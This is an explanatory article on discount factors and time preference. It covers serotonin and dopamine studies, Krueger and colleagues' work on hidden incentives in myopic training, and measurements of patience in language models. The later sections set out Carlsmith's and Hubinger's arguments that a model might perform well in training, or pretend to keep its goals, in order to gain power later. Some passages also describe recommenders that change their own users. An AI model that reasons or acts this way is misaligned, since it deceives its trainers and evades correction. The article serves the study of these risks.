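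Iigaya and colleagues found that the mice used two strategies. When a mouse started a new trial within about 7 seconds, it mostly repeated its last choice if that had been rewarded and switched if it had not. After longer breaks, its choices reflected dozens of earlier trials, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Stimulation raised the learning rate of this slower process. Models in which stimulation acted as a reward, or made real rewards seem larger, fitted the choices less well.

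γ had little part in this task because any reward came straight after the choice, so serotonin must have influenced something else. There were only four mice with light-sensitive serotonin neurons, however, and they had a lower learning rate than ordinary mice on trials without stimulation. Stimulation raised it to roughly the normal level. The experiment therefore doesn't show that extra serotonin can make a healthy mouse learn faster than usual.

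In *Activity patterns of serotonin neurons underlying cognitive flexibility* (Matias, Lottem and colleagues, 2017), serotonin neurons responded when outcomes were either better or worse than expected. A signal that rises with errors in either direction could make an animal learn faster, but it can't indicate whether to raise or lower an estimate.

In *Serotonin neurons modulate learning rate through uncertainty*, Grossman, Bari and Cohen (2022) distinguish expected from unexpected uncertainty. An animal can estimate expected uncertainty from the average size of its recent prediction errors, and unexpected uncertainty from how far the latest error exceeds that average. If the animal has learned that a port gives a reward half the time, every outcome produces an error of 0.5, so none is surprising. If the port gives a reward 90% of the time, the average error is 0.18 but a missed reward produces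 an error of 0.9, so the learning rate should rise after the miss.

Grossman and colleagues found that the behaviour of mice and the activity of their serotonin neurons varied with both types of uncertainty. Temporarily inhibiting these neurons changed the mice's learning much as removing the ability to adjust the learning rate changed learning in the researchers' model. These results give serotonin part of the role that Doya assigned to acetylcholine, and part of the role that Yu and Dayan divided between acetylcholine and noradrenaline.

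### Serotonin as a signal of value

Harkin et al. (2025) argue in *A prospective code for value in the serotonin system* that serotonin neurons may instead signal how much reward an animal expects. They note that theories based on reward, surprise, salience or uncertainty each explain only some of these neurons' activity. Richard Naud, the study's senior author, told uOttawa that serotonin's message "closely matches the expectation of future rewards".

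A reviewer's comment published with a follow-up paper, *Extracting Value Coding Features from Individual Serotonin Neurons*, summarises the proposed signal as roughly a compressed version of value plus its rate of change. A neuron could produce this signal if its firing gradually built up a restraint on further firing. Suppose the expected reward jumps from 0 to 10 and the neuron's output starts at 10. If the restraint grows until it equals the output, both settle at 5. When the expected reward returns to 0, the restraint lingers and the output briefly falls to −5, which would appear as a dip below the neuron's resting rate.

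A signal of value can easily look like a signal of γ. The value of a coming reward increases as the remaining wait gets shorter, so neurons that signal value should fire during the wait, as the neurons Miyazaki recorded in 2011 did. Stimulating them might make the animal overestimate the coming reward and stay longer. Researchers could tell the two signals apart by changing the size of the reward and keeping the delay the same, which would change the reward's value but not γ.

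The serotonin signal may differ between parts of the brain, which is another problem for the idea that it controls a single setting. In *Opponent control of reinforcement by striatal dopamine and serotonin* (2025), Cardozo Pinto and colleagues recorded dopamine and serotonin in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the lower striatum, in mice. Rewards increased dopamine signalling there and decreased serotonin signalling. Weakening either response alone impaired learning modestly, but weakening both disrupted it severely. When the researchers produced both responses artificially, the mice learned new associations.

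The idea that dopamine and serotonin oppose each other predates the new results. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, a 2017 review, describes a model in which brief serotonin responses signal errors in predicting punishment. The new results suggest that a fall in serotonin helps teach the animal about reward, whereas in Doya's proposal it would only make the animal discount future rewards more steeply. If serotonin also falls in the nucleus accumbens when the animal gets a reward that excites many serotonin neurons elsewhere, no single number could describe its level across the brain.

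### Many discount factors at once

Doya's proposal suggests one discount factor, γ, that serotonin can raise or lower, but the brain might instead use many at once. Masset, Tano and colleagues tested this in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (2025). They trained mice to associate different cues with a reward delayed by 0.6 to 9.4 seconds, and recorded 50 dopamine neurons in eight mice.

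A neuron that uses discount factor γ should respond to a cue in proportion to γᵗ, where t is the delay. Its response to the longest delay should be about 40% of its response to the shortest if γ is 0.9 per second, and about 0.2% if γ is 0.5. The researchers estimated each neuron's discount factor by comparing its responses to the cues. The estimates varied widely, and neurons with a high γ in this task tended to have a high γ in a second task. Masset told Harvard's molecular and cellular biology department that researchers had previously dismissed this variation as noise.

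The variation could be useful because values calculated at several discount factors contain information that a single value lacks. Suppose cue A predicts 1 unit of reward in 2 seconds, and cue B predicts 2.44 units in 6 seconds.

| γ per second | Value of cue A | Value of cue B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.038 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.79 |

An agent that knew only the values for γ = 0.8 could not tell the cues apart. With the values for γ = 0.5 as well, it can work out when each reward will come. The reward's size cancels out of the ratio between the two values, which leaves

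V₀.₅ / V₀.₈ = (0.5/0.8)ᵗ

The ratio is 0.39 for cue A, so t is 2 seconds. It is about 0.06 for cue B, so t is 6 seconds. Once the agent knows the delay, it can divide either value by γᵗ to find the size of the reward.

The agent can also change its horizon without learning anything new. It can act on the first row of the table and choose A if it must leave in a few seconds, or act on the last row and choose B if it has plenty of time. Agent57, DeepMind's Atari program, similarly picked between policies with different discount factors at the start of an episode.

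This method is less reliable when several rewards may be coming. The agent then needs at least as many discount factors as there are possible reward times, and small errors can grow. Suppose a reward of 1 will come in 9 seconds, but the agent must allow for rewards at 9 seconds, 10 seconds or both. It can calculate the right answer from exact values at γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.95. But if the value at γ = 0.8 is 5% too high, it calculates a reward of 1.32 at 9 seconds and a penalty of 0.33 at 10 seconds.

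Having many discount factors would also help explain how serotonin could affect patience within seconds. In a standard temporal-difference learner, raising γ has no immediate effect on behaviour, because the agent acts on values it learned with the old γ until it revisits the states and updates them. But the mice in the stimulation experiments waited longer on the same trial as the stimulation. If serotonin does affect discounting, the brain must either recalculate values when it plans or already hold values for several discount factors and change how much each one counts.

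Tanaka and colleagues proposed the second option in 2007. They suggested that different parts of the striatum predict reward over different time spans, each with its own fixed γ, and that serotonin strengthens some parts relative to others.

Later evidence supports the idea that different regions work over different time spans, but not in the arrangement Tanaka and colleagues found. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, a 2024 study of rats, reports that dopamine signals discounted future rewards most slowly in the lower striatum and fastest in its upper, outer part. Tanaka and colleagues had found the fastest discounting in the lower part. The studies used different species and methods, and Tanaka's brain scans measured blood oxygen, which depends on much more than dopamine. Still, the disagreement makes it harder to say which mixture of time spans serotonin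 would be changing.

### Where a brain's discount factor might come from

Campbell and colleagues looked for a circuit that calculates the prediction error. They used light to activate neurons in the nucleus accumbens of mice in seven patterns, such as steady pulses and upward or downward ramps, and measured how dopamine responded. The activated neurons stood in for the value estimate, V. In continuous time, if no reward arrives, the prediction error is

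δ = dV/dt + (ln γ)V

The first term is positive when value rises and negative when it falls. The second is negative whenever V is positive and γ is below 1, so a steady input should push dopamine below its resting level. Consistent with both effects, Campbell and colleagues found that dopamine jumped when the stimulation began, stayed slightly low while it continued and dropped when it ended. A model with γ fixed at 1, which removes the second term, predicted the responses less well.

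The circuit added a quick positive response to a slower negative one, and the balance between them determined γ. From this balance, Campbell and colleagues estimated a γ of 0.53 per second, close to the 0.56 that Masset and colleagues had measured. A third group had found about 0.9. A reward's weight halves in about 1.1 seconds at 0.53 and in about 6.6 seconds at 0.9. Researchers have yet to change the balance in this circuit and test whether an animal's patience changes too.

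Forgetting can also make learned values shrink with distance from a reward, even when γ = 1. Kato and Morita (2025), in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, model an animal that walks through five states to a reward of 1, with α = 0.15 and γ = 1. In one version, forgetting shrinks all its value estimates by 1% at every step.

Every state would end up with a value of 1 if the agent did not forget. Forgetting shrinks each estimate by about 5% between visits, and learning has to make up the loss. The estimates stay level from one run to the next only when the prediction error at each state is about 34% of that state's value. The last state before the reward therefore has a value of 0.74, and each earlier state has about 75% of the value of the next, down to 0.24 for the first state. The values fall off almost as if γ were 0.75, even though the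 agent does not discount.

A higher learning rate would partly undo this. With α = 0.5 and the same forgetting, each state would keep about 92% of the next one's value. In the simple chain without forgetting, the learning rate only affected how quickly the agent learned the right values, but here it also changes the values the agent ends up with.

Forgetting and true discounting produce different prediction errors. An agent with γ = 0.75 and no forgetting eventually predicts its discounted reward correctly, so its errors along the path disappear. The forgetful agent's errors persist and grow as it approaches the reward. Kato and Morita use this to explain why dopamine in some experiments ramps up as an animal nears a reward. They propose that forgetting is stronger towards the middle of the striatum, which would support flexible learning, and weaker towards the outside, which would support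 stable habits.

### What carries over to artificial agents

The mathematics of prediction errors applies to both brains and machines, so an engineer can give an artificial agent several discount factors whether or not dopamine neurons use them. Fedus and colleagues averaged values from many discount factors to produce hyperbolic weights. Harvard MCB reports that the team that made the dopamine recordings also explored the advantages of learning at several timescales in artificial neural networks. An overseer could not read the horizon of an agent with several discount factors from a single γ. The overseer would also need to know how the agent chooses between its sets of values, and whether that choice can change during use.

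The effect of forgetting should also carry over, at least to an agent that keeps a separate estimate for each state. Amit and colleagues' result that a penalty on large values can have the same effect as a lower γ is consistent with this. Engineers often use weight decay, which shrinks a neural network's weights slightly at each update. This might similarly shorten the horizon of a network that learns values, but the weights affect many states at once, so the calculation for five separate states can't predict by how much.

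Serotonin's supposed role as γ is only an analogy. Raising γ in the training formula gives later rewards more weight by definition. Stimulating serotonin neurons can make mice wait longer, but it may do so by changing learning rates, confidence or expected reward, so we can learn little from this about what γ does in a machine. The biology also doesn't imply that training would give a large network its own setting for patience, though a designer can include one, as Agent57's designers did.

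The experimental methods are more useful. Suppose researchers alter the activity inside a trained network and it starts to choose a larger, later reward over a smaller, immediate one. The network may now give more weight to the future, be more confident that the later reward will arrive, or be less inclined to act. To test whether confidence explains the change, the researchers could make the later reward certain. To test whether reluctance to act explains it, they could require the network to act repeatedly to get the later reward, as Taira and colleagues did with the lever. If the alteration still made the network choose the later reward in both tests, a change in its time preference would be a much better explanation.

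## How training on immediate reward can still produce far-sighted behaviour

Setting γ to 0, so that an agent is trained only on immediate reward, does not always make it short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave an early demonstration of this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They built small learning problems in which an agent can give up some reward now to improve its own situation later, then checked whether agents trained only on immediate reward learned to do so.

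An "auto-induced distributional shift" is a change that a program causes in its own future inputs. Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how well it predicts what users will click. The recommender can raise its score by predicting more accurately or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. Myopic training should hide the incentive to change the user base, because the benefit comes later.

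### A game against one's own last move

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In Krueger and colleagues' version, the agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
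| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. But cooperating also puts the agent in the lower row on the next step, where either move earns 1 more than it would in the upper row. Cooperating therefore loses 1/2 now and gains 1 on the next step, which makes it worthwhile only if γ is above 1/2. At γ = 0 the agent should always defect, even though it then earns −1/2 per step and constant cooperation would earn 0. Cooperation counts as failure here because the training was meant to produce short-sighted behaviour.

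The basic learner has one adjustable number, which sets its probability of defecting, and it doesn't receive its previous move as input. After each move, a standard method called REINFORCE makes that move more likely if the reward was positive and less likely if it was negative. For any fixed probability of defecting, the current move is independent of the last one, so defecting earns 1/2 more on average and the updates tend to make it more likely. As expected, the basic learners almost never settled on cooperation.

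### What an outer loop changes

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning rates that trains many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it compares their latest rewards and replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. It also makes small random changes to each learner's learning rate. The learners still used γ = 0 and the rewards were the same, but large populations now often learned to cooperate.

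The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. Larger populations cooperated more, probably because they were more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative learners for the outer loop to copy. Shorter intervals also increased cooperation, because the learners' own updates push them towards always defecting and a shorter interval gives the outer loop more chances to counteract this.

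A second test produced the same pattern without a game. At each step, the learner had to predict two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, so predicting zero for both minimised the expected error on that step. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other would be exactly zero on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of zero adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the error caused by the other number's variance on the next step. Ordinary learners did not accept the extra error now to reduce it later, while learners under population-based training often did.

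This happens partly because the outer loop selects over a longer span than the learners do. With an interval of ten steps, it scores each learner on the tenth reward, which depends on the ninth move. A learner that has always cooperated scores 0, and one that has always defected scores −1/2. The learner's own update never credits the ninth move with the tenth reward, but copying the winner preserves whatever made the ninth move cooperative. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with an outer REINFORCE learner that maximised total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

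Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, when the outer loop used the reward from only a single move. This can happen because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it earns more than one that usually defects. A population of five, adapted from the paper's appendix, illustrates the effect if we ignore the learners' own updates.

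Suppose all five learners are cooperating and earning 0, and then one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 because its previous move was cooperative, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. On the next step, the copy earns 1/2 for the same reason, but the original defector earns −1/2. The loop copies one over the other, which changes nothing because both defect. A step later, both earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so the loop begins to replace the defectors with cooperators. A learner that has just switched back earns −1 for one step, but its replacement is also a cooperator. Defecting raises a learner's reward only if it has just cooperated, so defection can't spread far.

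### Cooperation without an outer loop

An outer loop may not be necessary for far-sighted behaviour if a correlation between present and past moves is enough to produce it. Krueger and colleagues tested this with Q-learning at γ = 0. The agent estimates the value of each move as the average of all the rewards that have followed it. It chooses at random 10% of the time and otherwise makes the move with the higher estimate, so it makes the other move on about 5% of steps. In three of the first five runs in the paper, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

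The reward table suggests why. While the agent mostly cooperates, its previous move was cooperative 95% of the time, so an occasional defection earns on average

0.95 × ½ + 0.05 × (−½) = 0.45

The other averages follow in the same way.

| What the agent is mostly doing | Average reward for defecting | Average reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | +0.45 | −0.05 |
| Defecting | −0.45 | −0.95 |

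Defecting is better by 0.5 in each row, so an agent that compared moves within a row would always defect. But this agent's estimates mix the two rows. Most of its experience of cooperating comes from the first row and most of its experience of defecting from the second, so it is likely to compare −0.05 for cooperating with −0.45 for defecting.

While the agent mostly cooperates, its rare defections earn about +0.45, and the estimate for defecting rises until it overtakes the estimate for cooperating. The agent then switches to defecting. Almost every move is now a defection that follows another defection, so the estimate for defecting falls quickly towards −0.45. The estimate for cooperating hardly changes, because the agent seldom updates it and it already averages a long history. This stale estimate is soon the higher of the two again, and the agent goes back to cooperating.

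This is an illustration and not a trace of a real run, since it ignores the moves on which the agent switches. One prediction doesn't depend on that simplification. If the two estimates are equal, both must equal the average reward over the whole run. An agent that cooperates a fraction p of the time earns p from its earlier cooperation, loses p/2 for its present cooperation, and starts from −1/2:

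average reward = p − p/2 − ½ = (p − 1)/2

In the cooperative runs, both estimates hovered around −0.07. That gives p = 0.86, within the range that Krueger and colleagues observed.

The result is fragile, though. In a larger set of 30 runs, which includes the first five, only 10 ended in cooperation. The researchers also had to set the agent's first "previous move" to cooperation and give it one invented memory in which defecting had earned −1/2. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. Early on, each estimate rests on only a few rewards, so a few cooperative moves made while the agent is mostly defecting can lower the estimate for cooperating too far to recover. In the runs that ended in defection, the estimates were about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting, close to the second row of the table.

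Where cooperation took hold, it lasted through much longer runs of 50,000 steps. Krueger and colleagues did not prove that it would last forever, and work on games between two learners gives some reason for doubt. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes simulations in which two Q-learners can each put two dollars into a pool that grows before they split it equally. They often cooperated, in cycles, although they couldn't remember past moves and so couldn't punish each other for defecting. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024, revised August 2026), Xu and Zhao prove that cooperation between such learners eventually disappears if they explore enough. The time this takes grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises, so an experiment can easily end before it happens. Their proof doesn't cover an agent that plays against its own past, but it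 shows that a pattern can survive a long run without being permanent.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and rotates them through the copies, for example after every step. Cooperating still makes the next step worth 1 more, but another learner gets the benefit. Because cooperation then raises a competitor's score, the outer loop no longer favours it. If there are more learners than steps between outer-loop updates, each update happens before any learner returns to an environment it has influenced.

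Swapping also breaks the correlation that misleads Q-learning, because the previous move in each environment came from a different learner. With swapping, no Q-learning run ended in majority cooperation. Swapping also reduced cooperation under population-based training almost to the level of the plain learners, though a population of ten with an interval of one step still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

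The remedy did not work in a more complicated test, a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which article the user will click and puts the likeliest one at the top. The simulated user then becomes more interested in that kind of article. Users of that type also return more often the more they already liked the top article. The network trains only to predict the current click, but its recommendations change both who comes back and what they like.

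Krueger and colleagues compared 20 recommenders that learned separately with 20 under an outer loop that copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. They ran each setup 20 times. The outer loop improved accuracy faster, but it also made the mix of users change faster and users' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated.

The simulation was built so that some of this change would happen under any recommender. The faster change might also be a side effect of faster learning, so the researchers compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those under the outer loop had changed their users more when accuracy was above 60% but less when it was below, which suggests that only fairly accurate recommenders can exploit the opportunity to change their users. The pattern also appeared only when the initial mix of users was roughly even and the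 mix changed faster than individual users' interests.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes under the outer loop, and without an outer loop it mainly made learning worse. Unlike the copies of the game, which stay interchangeable however long the learners play, the copies of the news site become different from one another, so a recommender that moves from a site full of sports fans to one full of political readers needs different predictions. Real platforms would have the same difficulty, and most can't create spare copies of their users.

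Few developers use population-based training on their largest models, but many compare several training runs and keep the best. *Non-myopia stories*, an essay that collects reasons why an AI might come to care about events after its training episode, suggests that this tuning is a weak outer loop, but leaves open whether the selection is strong enough to matter. Choosing the best of 16 runs supplies at most 4 bits of information, whereas Krueger's outer loop selected again after every interval. Some automated tuning methods also select repeatedly. Elfwing and colleagues, for instance, tuned discount factors through a competition between twelve copies, with a new selection every 100 episodes.

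Selection for far-sighted behaviour also requires something that persists between episodes, such as a shared codebase, a store of notes or a population of returning users. If the environment resets completely after each episode, a sacrifice in one can't improve the next, so far-sighted behaviour gives no advantage for an outer loop to reward.

### When the immediate reward contains a forecast

An agent can also learn long-term behaviour from immediate reward if whoever assigns the reward thinks about the long term. *Non-myopia stories* credits this criticism of myopic training to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In the essay's example, a model adds one feature to a program in each episode, and a human judge immediately scores the feature by guessing how many new users it will attract. The model earns more reward if it can predict the judge's scores. One way to do this is to work out how many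 users each possible feature would attract after release, then choose the one that would attract the most. Myopic training can therefore reinforce planning for the company's growth.

The corridor robot gives an exact version. Suppose its trainer scores each step immediately with the discounted value that the step leads to at γ = 0.9. The first step to the right scores 6.56 and the step to the left scores 4, so a robot trained at γ = 0 walks to the fast charger. For any such set of scores M, there is an ordinary reward that makes the same behaviour best under long-horizon training:

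R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest M available in the next state)

For the first step to the right, this gives 6.56 − 0.9 × 7.29 = 0. The next three steps also give 0, and the last gives 10 because the episode ends there and no next state's value is subtracted. These are exactly the rewards of the original task. An engineer who sees γ = 0 in the training code therefore can't conclude that the best policy is short-sighted without checking how the trainer produced the scores.

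Myopic training moves the work of forecasting from the agent to the overseer. With ordinary training, a chess program can discover a strange opening that wins, because the reward comes from the result of the game. With immediate scores, the overseer has to recognise the opening as good when the program plays it. But the overseer also gains some control, since a step that looks bad earns nothing even if it would have led to high reward later. The main dispute about methods such as MONA is whether that control is worth missing good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise.

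The equivalence is about which behaviour is best and doesn't determine what a model learns internally. The model might learn to do what the judge would approve of, or to increase the number of users. Both goals can earn the same scores in training, but they would lead to different actions if the judge were removed.

### Goals that outlast the episode

A model could also acquire long-term goals when no outer loop selects for them and no judge looks ahead. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. They would do this only if they cared about something beyond the current episode, so much of the argument concerns how such goals could arise. Carlsmith defines an episode as the span of time over which training pressures the model to care about consequences, which may differ from what engineers call an episode.

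The argument's first assumption is that the model has goals in a meaningful sense. A robot that turns right merely out of habit has no goal, so we can't ask whether its goal is short-term or long-term. Carlsmith allows that a model may start with a mix of impulses and rules of thumb and form clearer goals only later, perhaps when it reflects on what it wants. Some people have adopted very long-term goals this way, but he doubts we can infer much about AI from them, since plenty of reflective people still choose to focus on the near future.

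The next premise is that goals have no time limit unless something adds one. *Non-myopia stories* argues that "collect as many stamps as possible" is simpler to specify than "collect as many stamps as possible before 11:59 pm today". Carlsmith gives the example of a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem. "Solve this problem" is a natural goal for it to learn, and nothing in that goal makes the solution stop mattering after five minutes.

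However, a goal can lack a time limit and still be short-sighted. A model might want its answer to be honest and care about nothing that happens as a result, so no later event affects whether it succeeds. The premise is therefore more convincing for goals about outcomes in the world, such as the number of stamps, than for goals about the model's own conduct. The argument also depends on how strongly training favours simple goals. Carlsmith gives the simplicity argument little independent weight, partly because a model must already represent ideas such as honesty and reward in detail, so a simpler goal may make the model only slightly simpler overall.

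Even if a model learns a time limit, the limit may not be measured in hours or days. Carlsmith points out that training could teach an assistant to finish within 100 clicks or keystrokes, and it's unclear how that limit would translate into calendar time. If the same assistant later takes one action a day, 100 actions will take more than three months.

The argument also depends on training not removing the long-term goal. If nothing in one episode can affect another, a model whose goal is to get gold coins over all time behaves exactly like one whose goal is to get them only in the current episode, so training can't penalise the longer-term goal.

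Finally, the long-term goal shows only when the model meets a situation where the two goals lead to different actions, such as a chance in deployment to give up coins now for more next year.

Each of these steps is plausible, but together they show only that long-term goals can arise from training on short episodes, not how often they do. Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that a somewhat better-than-human model would perform well in training in substantial part to gain power later. His estimate assumes that the model pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and was trained on varied real-world tasks with long horizons. He suggests training on shorter tasks as a fairly simple way to lower the risk, so the figure shouldn't be applied to myopic training.

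### Does training remove goals it doesn't reward?

The main reply is that training favours models that spend no effort on unrewarded ends. Carlsmith imagines the maths model using its five minutes to write an impassioned letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. Even if the letter makes an eventual solution more likely, the model gets no reward for it, and training pushes it away from this behaviour. Training also works against a model that merely checks whether each action could serve some distant purpose, because the checking takes time that another model spends on the task.

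Carlsmith thinks this disadvantage probably outweighs any advantage long-term goals have from being simpler, at least for models that perform well in training only as a means to power. Such a model has to work out why good performance serves its goal and keep looking for chances to act on that goal. Developers could increase the disadvantage by giving models less time to think.

How much training penalises extra reasoning depends on the method. A per-token discount penalises it, but most language model training has no discount, so extra reasoning doesn't directly reduce reward unless the trainers penalise length in another way or the model reaches its length limit. The reply is therefore weaker for undiscounted training than it first appears. A model with a long-term goal may also need very little reasoning about that goal in most episodes, if it has learned that doing the task well is the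 best policy.

Evan Hubinger has argued that training might create long-term goals because such goals can raise reward. *Non-myopia stories* explains the argument with a model that is meant to collect stamps of every colour but wants only blue ones. If the model cares only about today, it passes up the other stamps and earns less reward. If it cared about blue stamps indefinitely, and understood that training would change a model that ignored the other colours, it might collect every colour for now to keep its goal, and so earn full reward. An update that lengthened the model's horizon would therefore improve its score, and might be easier to make than one that corrected its preference for blue stamps.

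The difficulty is that training changes a model in small steps, and each step generally has to improve the reward. If one step makes a model care about blue stamps until tomorrow instead of until tonight, it may gain nothing by pretending, since it will still be in training tomorrow. Carlsmith compares this with a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future, and asks whether a tiny change to his brain could make him devote himself to the distant future. That seems unlikely, but Carlsmith doesn't rule out Hubinger's route, because intuition is a poor guide to what many small changes can achieve in a model with so many parameters.

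Instead of waiting for wasted effort to reduce the model's reward, trainers can offer it a choice between coins now and more coins in a later episode, and penalise it for choosing the later coins. This is much like the button that Xu and Hubinger proposed as a test of myopia. The choice reveals a preference that was previously hidden from training. Carlsmith considers this promising before a model understands that it is in training. After that, a model that wants coins over all time may take the immediate ones because it expects training to change it otherwise. Passing the test would then be weak evidence that the long-term goal had gone.

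Some training may unintentionally make models choose between their own reward and helping in another episode. Suppose several copies of a model work on one codebase and the trainers score each copy on its own part. A copy that spends time helping another loses some of its own reward, so training discourages concern for the other copy's episode. If the trainers score the whole project instead, helping becomes part of the task.

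The reply also holds only if reward within the episode is the only pressure on the model. Developers add another if they choose between finished models by how much customers have benefited after six months. A model that gives up a little reward in each episode for better results later could win that comparison, for the same reason that cooperators won under Krueger's outer loop. The inner training would still penalise the sacrifice, so the outcome would depend on how often developers choose this way and from how many models.

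## Time preferences measured in language models

Training on short episodes can leave a model with long-term goals, so researchers can't infer a model's time preference from its training settings alone. They have to look at its choices. The standard method, taken from experiments on people, is to offer the model a series of choices between a smaller, sooner payment and a larger, later one, find where its preference switches, and fit a discount curve to the switching points.

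### From choices to a discount curve

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, asked language models eight questions, each a choice between a sooner and a later payment. The later payment was always 20 cents in four weeks. The sooner one, due in one week, fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the eighth. The model had to name the first question in which it would choose to wait.

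One DeepSeek model answered 7. This means it would take 15 cents in one week over 20 cents in four, but would turn down 14 cents and wait. Its switching point is therefore about 14.5 cents. If it discounts exponentially by γ per week, then 14.5γ = 20γ⁴, so

γ³ = 14.5/20 = 0.725

and γ is about 0.90 per week. If it discounts hyperbolically, then

14.5/(1+κ) = 20/(1+4κ)

and κ is about 0.145 per week.

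Both curves fit this answer perfectly but diverge at longer delays. $100 in a year is worth 38 cents today on the exponential curve and about $12 on the hyperbolic one. A second set of questions, with the 20 cents coming in 13 weeks instead of four, would separate them, because a model that discounts exponentially would switch at 5.5 cents and one that discounts hyperbolically at 7.9. *Utility Engineering* (2025) used many delays, offering GPT-4o $1,000 now or various sums 1 to 60 months later, and GPT-4o's choices lay close to a hyperbolic curve.

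A discount curve fitted to a model's choices means little unless the model waits more often as the later payment grows and less often as the delay lengthens. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested this with later payments of about $25, $55 and $85. Most models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern. The eight-question task can't detect this problem, because the model reports only one switching point. A model that picked a number from 1 to 8 at random would look moderately patient on average.

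### How far instructions shift the answers

Mazyaki and colleagues tested 12 models from six companies. They converted each answer to a discount factor for the three-week delay, from 0.62 for the least patient answer to 0.95 for the most patient. They then told the models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" and measured the difference between the average discount factors under the two instructions, which could be at most 0.33.

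Only two models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, came close to that maximum. Some of the others, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. The two responsive models also waited longer when told to act as a finance minister and for less time when told to imagine a national disaster. Telling models that they lived in Iran, the USA or Europe made no clear difference.

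Among the unresponsive models, Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer every time, while GPT-4o and the smaller Llama model gave scattered answers. Neither pattern is good evidence of a time preference. A model can repeat "2" without weighing anything, and scattered answers may be guesses. The large shifts in the two responsive models show that they understood the instruction, but also that one sentence could override whatever preference they had. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

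### Looking for time preference inside a model

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) investigated which layers of a language model turn information about time into a choice. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called activations. They studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model that answers without a separate reasoning stage.

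They first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell short-term from long-term options using the model's activations. The best probe, at layer 26, was right 99.2% of the time. A probe can pick up information the model never uses, so they also ran the model on pairs of prompts with different time horizons, copied the activations of one component from one run into the other, and checked whether the model's preference changed. A component in layer 24 that moves information between words had one of the largest effects. Two quicker methods, which estimate such effects from gradients, identified the same part of the network.

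That part is large, however, running from layer 17 to layer 35, roughly the upper half of the model. A probe in many of the same layers could also detect how reliable a chain of reasoning had been. The researchers have found where the model handles time, but not a component devoted to patience.

The model's activations predict whether it will choose the short-term or the long-term option. Activations for time horizons from seconds to centuries form ordered clusters, which merge into two clearly separated groups, one for each preference, between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply.

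Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to change the preference by adding a fixed vector to the activations, a technique called steering. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one by about 3.4. If their score is read as log-odds, the chance of the long-term completion rose from about 54% to 80%. The opposite vector pushed the model towards the short term. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22 and less well at layer 26, where the probe was most accurate. At slightly higher steering strengths, the model's writing got worse.

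Steering could have changed what the model tended to write about without changing how it valued delay. In open-ended answers, steering in one direction made the model write about urgent triage, and steering in the other made it write about strategy. A model steered toward strategy might pick the long-term option because of its wording. Researchers could check this by keeping the wording fixed and varying the sums. If steering changes the discounting itself, the sum at which the model switches options should move smoothly with the strength of the steering vector.

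When the prompt gave no deadline, the model kept its preference after the researchers swapped the order of the options. They then offered it $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and set a deadline between one and five years away. Only the first option could pay out in time, yet the model chose the second 47–53% of the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Of the 29 other models they tested, only frontier ones, such as the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly in 95–100% of cases. The smaller Claude models did so with a shortcut that failed at longer deadlines.

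On a standard 27-question test, the models' hyperbolic discount rates were below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 in 100 days is worth $43 today to a person and more than $67 to a model. *LLM economicus?* (2024) had found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people over delays of one month to 50 years. The two studies used different models and different questions, so they don't show that models have become more patient. The prompt can also reverse the result. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter one more patient.

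### Agents whose choices have later effects

Choosing 20 cents in four weeks has no consequences for a model. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) put models in a simulated job search, where patience affects how well they do. Each day an unemployed worker receives a benefit and one job offer. The worker can accept the offer and earn that wage from then on, or reject it and wait for a better one.

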